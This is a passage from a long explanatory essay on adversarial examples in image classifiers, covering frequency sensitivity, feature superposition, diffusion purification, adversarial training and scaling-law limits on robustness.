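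If a strong response to high frequencies were the main weakness, weakening that response should make a network much harder to fool. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and a kernel responds strongly to rapid variation only if its neighbouring weights differ sharply. Having noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother kernels, the researchers smoothed those of an ordinary network by replacing each weight with

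w + ρ × (the sum of its eight neighbours).

Smoothing with ρ = 1 raised accuracy under projected gradient descent at about 8/255 from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the smoothed network, so it may have lost some accuracy because its later layers no longer matched its first. The gain in robustness is still small, and they accept that smooth kernels don't always make a network robust.

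### Where networks are easiest to fool

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the findings on high- and low-frequency attacks contradictory. Much of this conflict disappears within individual datasets.

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding a single wave of fixed strength to every test picture and recording the error rate at each frequency. The waves were not aimed at any particular label, and they were strong, typically around 32 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues report the same for ImageNet, but those results leave out the finest detail, because they cover only waves that repeat up to 31 times across the picture, out of a possible 112.

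Adversarial perturbations against an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, much like random noise. They look high-frequency only compared with photographs, which are mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". They expected defences that remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, to fail, because an attacker can find errors at lower frequencies.

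The attack method also produces some of the fine grain. A max-norm attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) notes that taking signs turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. For example, a smooth wave becomes stripes with sharp edges, and about 19% of the stripes' squared length lies at higher frequencies than the original wave.

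#### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that attacks can succeed by changing only low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) asked whether low frequencies in particular helped the attacker's search, or whether any restriction would have. They limited attacks on ImageNet networks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number in each group (18.3% of all frequencies in one setting).

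Attacks restricted to low frequencies worked best of the four every time. An unrestricted attack was more effective than the low-frequency one against an undefended network, but less effective against defended networks. The defences, which all included adversarial training, left networks about as vulnerable to low-frequency changes as undefended ones. They had apparently protected mainly against higher-frequency changes, which ordinary attacks also use.

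On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. Against an adversarially trained network that mislabelled 12.9% of clean images, an unrestricted attack succeeded 54.6% of the time. Limiting the attack to the lowest 64 of the 1,024 frequencies reduced its success rate to 37.0%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies.

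#### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues attacked networks one frequency at a time and also measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected the output. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks responded most to high frequencies, while networks for ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) responded most to low to middle ones. They saw similar behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet pictures, so the difference seems to come from what the pictures contain rather than their size.

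They also trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest change within each frequency band that would fool a network. ImageNet and MNIST networks were easiest to fool at low frequencies and needed much larger changes at high ones. CIFAR-10 networks were about equally easy to fool across the range. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports something similar.

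| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet or TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, strong single waves | Sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies | The same, within the lower part of the range |
| Maiya and colleagues, attacks on one frequency at a time | Most vulnerable at high frequencies | Most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, smallest change that fools the network | Roughly even | Most vulnerable at low frequencies |
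| *A Spectral Perspective*, error rate by frequency | Sensitive at low and high frequencies | Much more vulnerable at low frequencies |

The studies disagree somewhat about CIFAR-10, but none of the ImageNet results supports the claim that ordinary networks are weakest at the highest frequencies. The claim may have spread because so many early experiments used CIFAR-10, as Maiya and colleagues argue.

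Yin and colleagues' networks labelled half of ImageNet's test pictures correctly from high frequencies alone, yet ordinary ImageNet networks seem to give the highest frequencies little weight. These results may differ partly because the severe filter left in some middle frequencies. A network given the unfiltered picture may also have less need of faint fine detail. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily make a network rely on every pattern that can predict the label.

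#### Whether the data or the network sets the pattern

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the data cause these differences. They swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image, which scrambles the picture without losing information. Networks trained on the swapped MNIST and ImageNet images were now easiest to fool at high frequencies. If the networks' design alone had determined where they were weak, the swap would have made no difference.

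The researchers also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, keeping a quarter of all frequencies, and trained a network on the filtered images. It reached 89.67% test accuracy, and an attacker needed much larger high-frequency changes to fool it. Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network a little longer on the filtered images also made it less sensitive to high-frequency changes.

This is the best evidence that CIFAR-10 networks respond to high frequencies because those frequencies help predict the label. It also counts against leftover random weights as the main cause. The filtered images never vary at high frequencies, so training on them gives no direct evidence about how to respond there. If leftover weights were the main cause, we would expect the network to stay sensitive to those frequencies.

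The network's design still has some influence, since the results for the swapped images did not exactly mirror those for the originals. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes this bias to the small sliding kernels of convolutional networks. Maiya and colleagues found the same differences between datasets with a second design, VGG-16, but it is also convolutional, so their check can't rule out an effect of convolution. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

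When Maiya and colleagues weighted the perturbations used in adversarial training towards low frequencies, robustness on ImageNet and TinyImageNet generally rose and clean accuracy fell. This would be expected if the networks had been using useful but fragile low-frequency patterns and the training had made them stop. With an extreme weighting, robustness on ImageNet dropped sharply, probably because the training then neglected the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply as the weighting increased, since high frequencies matter more there.

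### Whether the emphasis fades with scale

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI alignment, also made the frequency claim in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay about adversarial examples on the forum LessWrong. Dai argued that networks "put too much emphasis on high frequency features", and so tend to learn differently from people. Dai also complained that networks give a confident answer when pixel-level detail and overall shape point to different labels, instead of lowering their confidence.

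The first point describes CIFAR-10 networks better than ImageNet ones. The second fairly describes what happens under attack, but such confidence can be correct by the standards of the training data. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the faint inputs outweigh the visible one at the attacked point by about 18 to 3 in the log-odds, so even an ideal classifier would be almost certain of the label that people reject.

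A reply to Dai said that the overemphasis on high frequencies had turned out "not to be true at scale" and seemed specific to convolutional networks. The discussion that followed cited a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. (A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and relates them to one another, instead of sliding kernels over it.)

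Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The 87% figure therefore means that when the transformer's answer matched one of the two, it was usually the shape.

That is a move towards human behaviour, but it is weak evidence about frequency. Textures can be coarse, like a zebra's broad stripes, and the sharp outline of a shape contains high frequencies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size either. According to a follow-up comment, researchers may have been changing architectures and training methods to increase shape bias while also making models larger. The very large model needed a very large dataset, so more varied training images could be responsible.

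Shape bias has even less to do with small pixel attacks. It measures which of two large, visible cues contributes more to the score, whereas an attack exploits a cue's weight, which determines how much the score changes when the cue changes slightly. Suppose a classifier's score depends on a shape feature of ±1, with a weight of 8, and a faint feature of ±0.01, with a weight of 200. When both point to the correct class, shape contributes 8 to the score and the faint feature contributes 2. When they conflict, the classifier always follows shape, so its shape bias is 100%. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can lower the score by 0.48 through shape and by 12 through the faint feature. This changes the predicted label, because the score falls from 10 to about −2.5.

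A network with a strong shape bias could therefore be as easy to attack as any other. One person who replied to Dai conceded that adversarial examples still exist for such models, and predicted only that they would look less strange to people. The 87% figure can't show whether they look less strange, because it isn't computed from attacked images.

### What people notice

Much of the work on frequency relies on an assumption about human vision. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, while a network responds to both the low- and high-frequency parts, and they support this with examples. The assumption is too strong as a general claim, since people can see fine detail with enough contrast. A weaker version has better support. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, describes experiments in which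 people were generally more sensitive to changes in low frequencies than in high ones.

If that is right, two perturbations of the same size can differ greatly in visibility. Sharma and colleagues saw this in their own attacks. At a max-norm limit of 16/255, they could see the low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones. The pictures with visible perturbations still kept their meaning, so a standing woman still looked like one. They took the difference in visibility as a reason to doubt that the max norm is a good measure of what people see.

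Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, report that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger datasets. The two findings are compatible, because Maiya's group limited perturbations on ImageNet to 4/255, a quarter of the limit Sharma's group used. Both groups relied on looking at example images, so neither measured how often an ordinary viewer would notice the perturbations. High frequency makes a perturbation easier to hide, but the results suggest that a low-frequency one can also escape notice if its amplitude is small enough.

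People can also be sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained ImageNet classifiers adversarially and then searched for perturbations that would change those classifiers' labels. They allowed perturbations with a Euclidean distance of up to 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, about 130.

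The researchers showed people the perturbed pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The perturbations changed both the classifiers' labels and people's judgements of what the pictures showed. Random perturbations of the same size had no effect on people. So people, like networks, can tolerate a change in a random direction but respond strongly to one of the same size in a well-chosen direction.

But these changes were much larger than the smallest ones that fool ordinary networks. A distance of 30, spread evenly, is about 20 brightness steps per pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label with the equivalent of one step per pixel value, a total distance of about 1.5 at ImageNet size. The pictures also weren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people no longer saw the same thing in them.

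Gaziv and colleagues found their perturbations using networks that adversarial training had already made less sensitive to faint patterns. Their results therefore show which small changes affect both people and these robust networks, but not whether people respond at all to the patterns that ordinary networks use.

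## Interference between features inside the network

Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns nothing from them, so the first network's sensitivity must come from something other than a predictive pattern. Leftover random weights are one possible cause. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this overlap makes networks more vulnerable to attack.

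In this work, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. It need not predict the label, unlike a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, which correlates with the label.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two outputs but has to keep track of three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

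- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the layer multiplies each direction by that feature's value and adds the results. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so

reading of A = A − 0.5B − 0.5C,

and likewise for the others. If A is 1 and the other two are 0, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros and so recovers all three values exactly. But if A and B are both 1, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are 1, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

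Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on dense features represented only as many features as they had dimensions, while those trained on sparse features represented more, with occasional errors.

An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. If an input contains only A, raising B and C by 0.2 each lowers the reading of A from 1 to 0.8, although A hasn't changed.

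### Moving one feature through many others

The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 features share 20 dimensions and their directions spread out as evenly as possible, the dot product of any two is typically about 0.2 in size. Suppose an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with the target. The target's reading then changes by

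99 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2,

which is twenty times as much as changing the target itself by 0.01. With random signs, the total would typically be only 0.02. This is the same sum as in the linearity argument, with overlaps in place of weights.

The 99 features need have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this is why perturbations look like noise, since a faint mixture of unrelated features has no content that people would recognise. (They also call the noise high-frequency, which the ImageNet results don't support, but their explanation doesn't depend on it.)

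If the features occur independently, as in the basic toy experiments, the other 99 carry no information about the target. A network with enough dimensions would give them no weight when reading the target. The crowded network is sensitive to them only because it has too few dimensions. More data would not help, because superposition remains the best strategy for sparse features even with unlimited data, as Elhage and colleagues note. This makes overlap different from leftover random weights, which training could remove without reducing accuracy.

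Superposition therefore complicates the contrast between unfamiliar inputs and predictive patterns. As in the pattern explanation, the network puts weight on what the attacker changes, but not necessarily because those patterns help it predict the label. As in the unfamiliarity explanation, the attacked input is unusual, because it slightly activates many features while natural inputs activate only a few.

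An attack can also exploit a predictive pattern and the overlap between features at the same time. In the 100-feature example, the most damaging perturbation of a given Euclidean length puts about a fifth of its squared length on the target feature and four-fifths on the features that overlap with it. If the target feature predicts "frog", a new network trained on the perturbed images could learn something true about frogs from the target feature's share and nothing useful from the rest. This would fit the success of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment and Nakkiran's suggestion that standard attacks combine a real pattern with a quirk of the network.

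### Varying the overlap in toy networks

The networks that Elhage and colleagues attacked compress a list of feature values x and then rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b lets the network cancel small false readings. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Raising S makes the features sparser, which increases superposition. The researchers measured superposition in features per dimension, by adding up the squared entries of W and dividing by the number of dimensions. This works because a fully represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and so adds about 1 to the sum.

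The perturbations could be up to a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

If we ignore the ReLU and b, this relationship follows from the geometry. If n directions spread evenly over m dimensions, a perturbation of length 1 can change a single reading by up to √(n/m), so the squared error grows in proportion to n/m. That ratio is 1.5 for the triangle and 5 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, where the gain is a modest √5 ≈ 2.2. Gorton and Lewis argue that errors build up as an attacker exploits the overlap in one layer after another. Ten layers that each multiplied an error by 2.2 would multiply it by more than 2,000, but only if the worst direction in each layer led into the worst direction in the next. Like Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for AlexNet, this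 calculation shows only that large errors are possible.

Features per dimension can't be used to compare ordinary image classifiers, because it depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in a layer quadruples the measure, but in a ReLU network without bias terms it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. This isn't a problem for the toy networks, which use the same weights to store and read values and have to reproduce each value at its original size, so they can't rescale their weights without increasing the loss. Elhage and colleagues also define a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on scale, and it broadly agrees with the overall one.

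A more serious problem is that the experiment shows only a correlation. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, and a network that represents more features gives an attacker more to manipulate, whether or not the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis addressed the first of these problems. They trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied the share of features present in a typical input from 100% to 10%. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip at the sparsity where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained a second set of networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the second set had fewer features per dimension and was less vulnerable, so sparsity can't explain the difference.

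The comparison doesn't prove that lower superposition made the networks robust, since adversarial training could have changed both separately. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

### From readings to labels

In those experiments, vulnerability means a larger error in rebuilding the input, not a wrong label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies classification instead. In its synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network must pass the input through a layer with only m dimensions before choosing a label. Because the labeling rule is known,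 the researchers could recompute the correct label after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 pointing right, up, left and down. The score for class 1 is then its own evidence minus the evidence for class 3. If the evidence is 1.0 for class 1, 0.9 for class 2 and 0 for the others, the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.15 lowers class 1's score to 0.85, and the network switches to class 2, even though class 1 still has the most evidence.

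Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. However, it is not sufficient in every case. When three classes are represented by directions 120 degrees apart, each class's score is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half of the total evidence. The total is the same for every class, so the network always chooses correctly, and no attack can succeed without changing the correct label. Overlap harms classification only when it affects some classes more than others, as it usually will in a crowded layer.

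When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. A network with ten classes in five dimensions was still 87.2% accurate under attack. Crowding therefore seems to matter more than the number of features available to the attacker, which answers the second problem with the earlier correlation, at least for this task. In an independent replication, accuracy under attack also fell steadily as more classes shared each dimension. It was 70.5% with ten classes in five dimensions, compared with 79.5% for four classes in two dimensions, 50.4% for six and 18.7% for eight.

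Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as expected if the attacks worked through overlap between directions.

Another of their results is less informative than it looks. They derived the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k,

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

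where Wₑ holds the weights that store the input and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). But in a linear network, this direction is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A good attack should follow it whether or not any features overlap.

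#### Why interference might transfer

If each network arranged its features at random, a perturbation that exploits one network's overlaps would act as noise on another. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements, because a network does better if features that often occur together interfere as little as possible. They trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions on three kinds of data and tested 45 pairs for each kind.

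| Which classes tend to occur together | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Fixed pairs of classes | 33% |
| Neighbours, with the classes arranged in a ring | 98% |

The networks' arrangements also became more alike from the top row to the bottom. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have identical dot products, so the same perturbation works best against both.

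Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for predictive patterns than it first appears. Separately trained networks can share a weakness because their data have the same correlations between features, even if the features the attacker changes don't predict the label. This adds to the doubt about the scoring method in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, which relies on transfer. The relabelling experiments are still evidence for predictive patterns, since perturbations that only exploited interference would not teach a new network to recognise real photographs.

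The ring data don't cleanly separate the two explanations. If neighbouring classes often occur together, evidence for one makes the other more likely, and a network short of dimensions may use that correlation. In the replication, the directions for features that occurred together were sometimes less than 90 degrees apart, and they could merge into one when dimensions were scarce. Some of the sensitivity that transferred may therefore have been predictive.

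### Image networks

To look for interference in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict its effect on classes other than the original and the target, then compared the prediction with the actual effect of the pixel changes. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as predicted.

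On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. A high correlation is almost inevitable with two dimensions, because all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so moving towards one class must change the other scores in a fixed pattern. The two-dimensional network was also only 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

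Networks without a narrow layer are more relevant. Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large weights, which reduced the variation in the final layer's outputs from about 29 dimensions to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a penalty that would remove leftover random weights may make interference worse. With the mildest penalty, however, overlap between classes explained very little about the attacks. Overlap among features in earlier layers could matter more, but it is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of those features.

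Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in earlier layers indirectly. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It should be less accurate when the layer contains more features in superposition. With the same number of entries allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately.

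Another plausible reason for this, which Gorton and Lewis did not think of, is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint detail, so that fewer features are active on each image. The outputs would then be easier to rebuild even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 after the fast gradient sign method and 351 after projected gradient descent. Attacks that work by changing many features slightly would produce such an increase, but so might attacks that add real evidence for a second class, or any input unlike those used to fit the autoencoder. The count therefore doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

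Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were harder to attack than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. This may be evidence against superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples, because the narrow networks should be easier to attack if narrow layers force features to overlap more. However, the two kinds of network may have the same total number of neurons and learn the same features. If each layer can represent a different share of those features, there is no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow network. If every layer has to pass on the same information about an image, a narrow layer must hold more of it per neuron, and the finding does count against superposition as the main cause. The comparison is not decisive, because depth also changes much else about a network.

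### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks by making them drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

The test used Gorton and Lewis's design, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but scaled 30 features up to a maximum of 6 and the other 70 down to a maximum of 0.2. The strong features stood for robust ones and the faint features for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

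The match is exact, but the set-up makes it likely. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 in this data. That is five times the largest value a faint feature can take, so an attack could swamp any faint feature. Dropping a faint feature also adds little to the network's loss, because the loss depends on squared errors, and a feature a thirtieth as large as another contributes only about a nine-hundredth as much. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training had consistently led to more dropped features in the earlier, unscaled data.

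The networks in this test rebuild their inputs and have no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "faint". Elimadi acknowledges that this approximates Ilyas and colleagues' definition. If something similar happens in image networks, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing faint features. The pattern explanation would then also predict the lower superposition that Gorton and Lewis inferred in robust ResNet18s, so that result couldn't show whether the networks were originally vulnerable because of the faint features themselves or because those features overlapped with others.

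## What the remedies show about the cause

If adversarial examples fool networks because they are unfamiliar, moving an attacked image closer to the training data before classifying it should restore the right label, and training on more of the input space should also help. If they fool networks because the network puts heavy weight on fragile patterns, training that lowers those weights should help, but it should also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, since the patterns do predict the label. Both kinds of remedy help, but each tends to change the inputs and the weights together. We can therefore learn less about the cause from whether a remedy works than from how much accuracy is lost and which attacks still succeed.

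### Moving images back towards the data

Weili Nie and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy of this kind in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They add random noise to each incoming image to mask the attacker's changes. A diffusion model trained on clean images then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nobody has to retrain the classifier or choose in advance which attack to defend against.

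The first reported figures for robust accuracy compared well with those for adversarial training. But the purifier is random and takes many steps, so its gradients are unreliable and take a lot of computation. Later evaluators computed gradients through the whole process, averaged them over many random runs, and found adversarial examples that the original tests had missed. They measured robust accuracy well below the published figures, though purification still helped somewhat.

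The remaining benefit looks like support for the unfamiliarity explanation. But purification also changes how much each feature affects the classifier's score. Suppose a feature has variance v over all images, and the purifier adds noise with variance s². The best linear way to recover the feature's value, measured from its mean, is to multiply the noisy value by

v / (v + s²).

A feature that varies much more than the noise comes through almost unchanged, while one that varies much less nearly disappears. In the earlier example, v is 2 for the visible feature and 0.005 for the faint one, counting both the spread within each class and the gap between the classes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the multipliers are 0.97 and 0.074. The classifier's own weights stay the same, but its effective weight drops from 40 to about 3 on the faint feature and only from 2 to 1.9 on the visible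 one.

| | Without purification | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on natural data | 92.1% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy if an attacker can change each feature by 0.1 | 47.2% | 77.3% |

Purification makes this classifier more robust and less accurate, as the weighting explanation predicts. A real diffusion model is not linear and can use one part of a picture to reconstruct another. But it still loses detail that the noise has obscured, and that detail probably includes many faint predictive patterns. So the success of purification doesn't show that the classifier failed because the attacked images were unfamiliar.

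### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training became the standard remedy after Mądry and colleagues trained networks on iterative attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy they found for their robust networks under each kind of attack.

| | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Attack on the network itself | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Examples made against a separately trained robust copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
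| Examples made against an ordinary network of the same design | not reported | 85.6% |

On CIFAR-10, perturbations made against the ordinary network lowered the robust network's accuracy by less than two points. The relabelling experiments suggest that such perturbations usually contain faint evidence for the wrong class, so the robust network seems to give that evidence little weight. Perturbations made against a second robust network lowered the first one's accuracy by 23 points. Robust networks therefore still share weaknesses with one another, but these largely differ from those of ordinary networks.

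The robust network was also about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than the same CIFAR-10 design with ordinary training, which reached 95.2%. Losing useful but fragile patterns would explain this drop, but removing leftover random weights would not.

Robust training could also lower accuracy because the task is harder. An ordinary classifier has to separate only the training images, but a robust one has to separate the whole boxes of permitted perturbations around them, which can require a much more complicated decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but when trained on strong attacks they gave every image the same label. Larger networks fitted the attacked images increasingly well. Some of the accuracy lost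 on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to limited network size.

### Why success fits both explanations

Adversarial training adds points that are unlike natural images, and it also changes the network's weights. For a two-class linear classifier, these are two descriptions of the same procedure. As before, let c be the correct class's lead and S the sum of the absolute weights. Ordinary logistic training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−c)). The worst permitted perturbation reduces the lead by ε × S, so adversarial training minimises the average of

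log(1 + e^(−(c − ε × S))).

The perturbed images no longer appear in this formula, which now amounts to training on the natural images with a penalty for large weights. One can describe this as training the classifier on unfamiliar points or as penalizing its large weights, but the resulting classifier is the same.

Deep networks have no such exact formula, but the ambiguity remains. If natural images hardly vary in some direction, teaching a network that the label stays the same along it means teaching the network to respond weakly to changes in that direction.

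Adversarial training can't work by correcting errors one point at a time. If every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image moves up or down by exactly 8/255, there are 2^3,072 possible perturbations, or about 10^925. Training covers a negligible share of them, yet it protects many test images against new perturbations computed for those images. The network must have learned something that applies to many perturbations, and a weaker response to fragile patterns would have that effect.

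A few experiments come closer to separating the two causes. Training on images with added random noise exposes a network to unfamiliar inputs but barely penalises large weights. It hardly helped on MNIST, although it helped on synthetic line drawings. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the filtered dataset of Ilyas and colleagues both made networks more robust without training them on attacked images. On photographs, the evidence therefore favours heavy weight on patterns people cannot see as the cause. But neither method matched adversarial training, so experience with unfamiliar inputs may also help.

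### More data

Training on more natural data doesn't by itself make a network robust, as Kindermans and Staats found with their 66 million line drawings. CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images, has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues used CLIP to score how well images matched captions, where 1 is a perfect match. Real photographs typically scored about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scored about 0.25. The noise-like images their search produced scored at least 0.6.

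Extra images improve robustness much more when the network also trains on attacked versions of them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially on images from generative models. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its robust accuracy was about three points higher than that of any earlier network. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

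These networks lost less clean accuracy than the early robust ones. The best came within about a point of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested. That comparison makes the robust network look better than it should, because it trained on far more images and the best ordinary classifiers get nearly every CIFAR-10 test image right. Still, much of the eight-point loss in 2017 seems to have come from too little data or too small a network. The conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their model may therefore be milder in photographs. Photographs seem to contain more visible evidence than that model allows, though networks may need a great many examples to learn it.

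The gains don't show which explanation is right. Extra images may help a network find visible patterns to replace the fragile ones. They also give the trainer more starting points for exploring the surrounding space, which should help if Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's tube argument is correct.

### How far scaling can go

To estimate how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. In one of their models, the loss with perfect images is

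L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. For imperfect images, B and E also depend on the FID. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. The fitted value of E was 0.48 for perfect images, compared with 0.56 for images from one of the best generators. When the researchers converted the losses to accuracies, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, even with perfect images.

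Progress towards that ceiling would be extremely slow. The researchers estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is roughly a billion times the computation behind their best network. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, especially from one family of networks and one dataset, and better methods could change the estimate. The researchers beat the previous best result by nearly a point just by choosing the network's size more carefully, with a network less than a third as large and the same amount of training computation.

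#### Whether people would do better

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the networks have a permanent weakness, or that some attacked images no longer match their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined this using the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. The network would have mislabelled about 630 images without an attack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions, and then the three people labelled the clean versions.

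On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was about a quarter lower than on the clean versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

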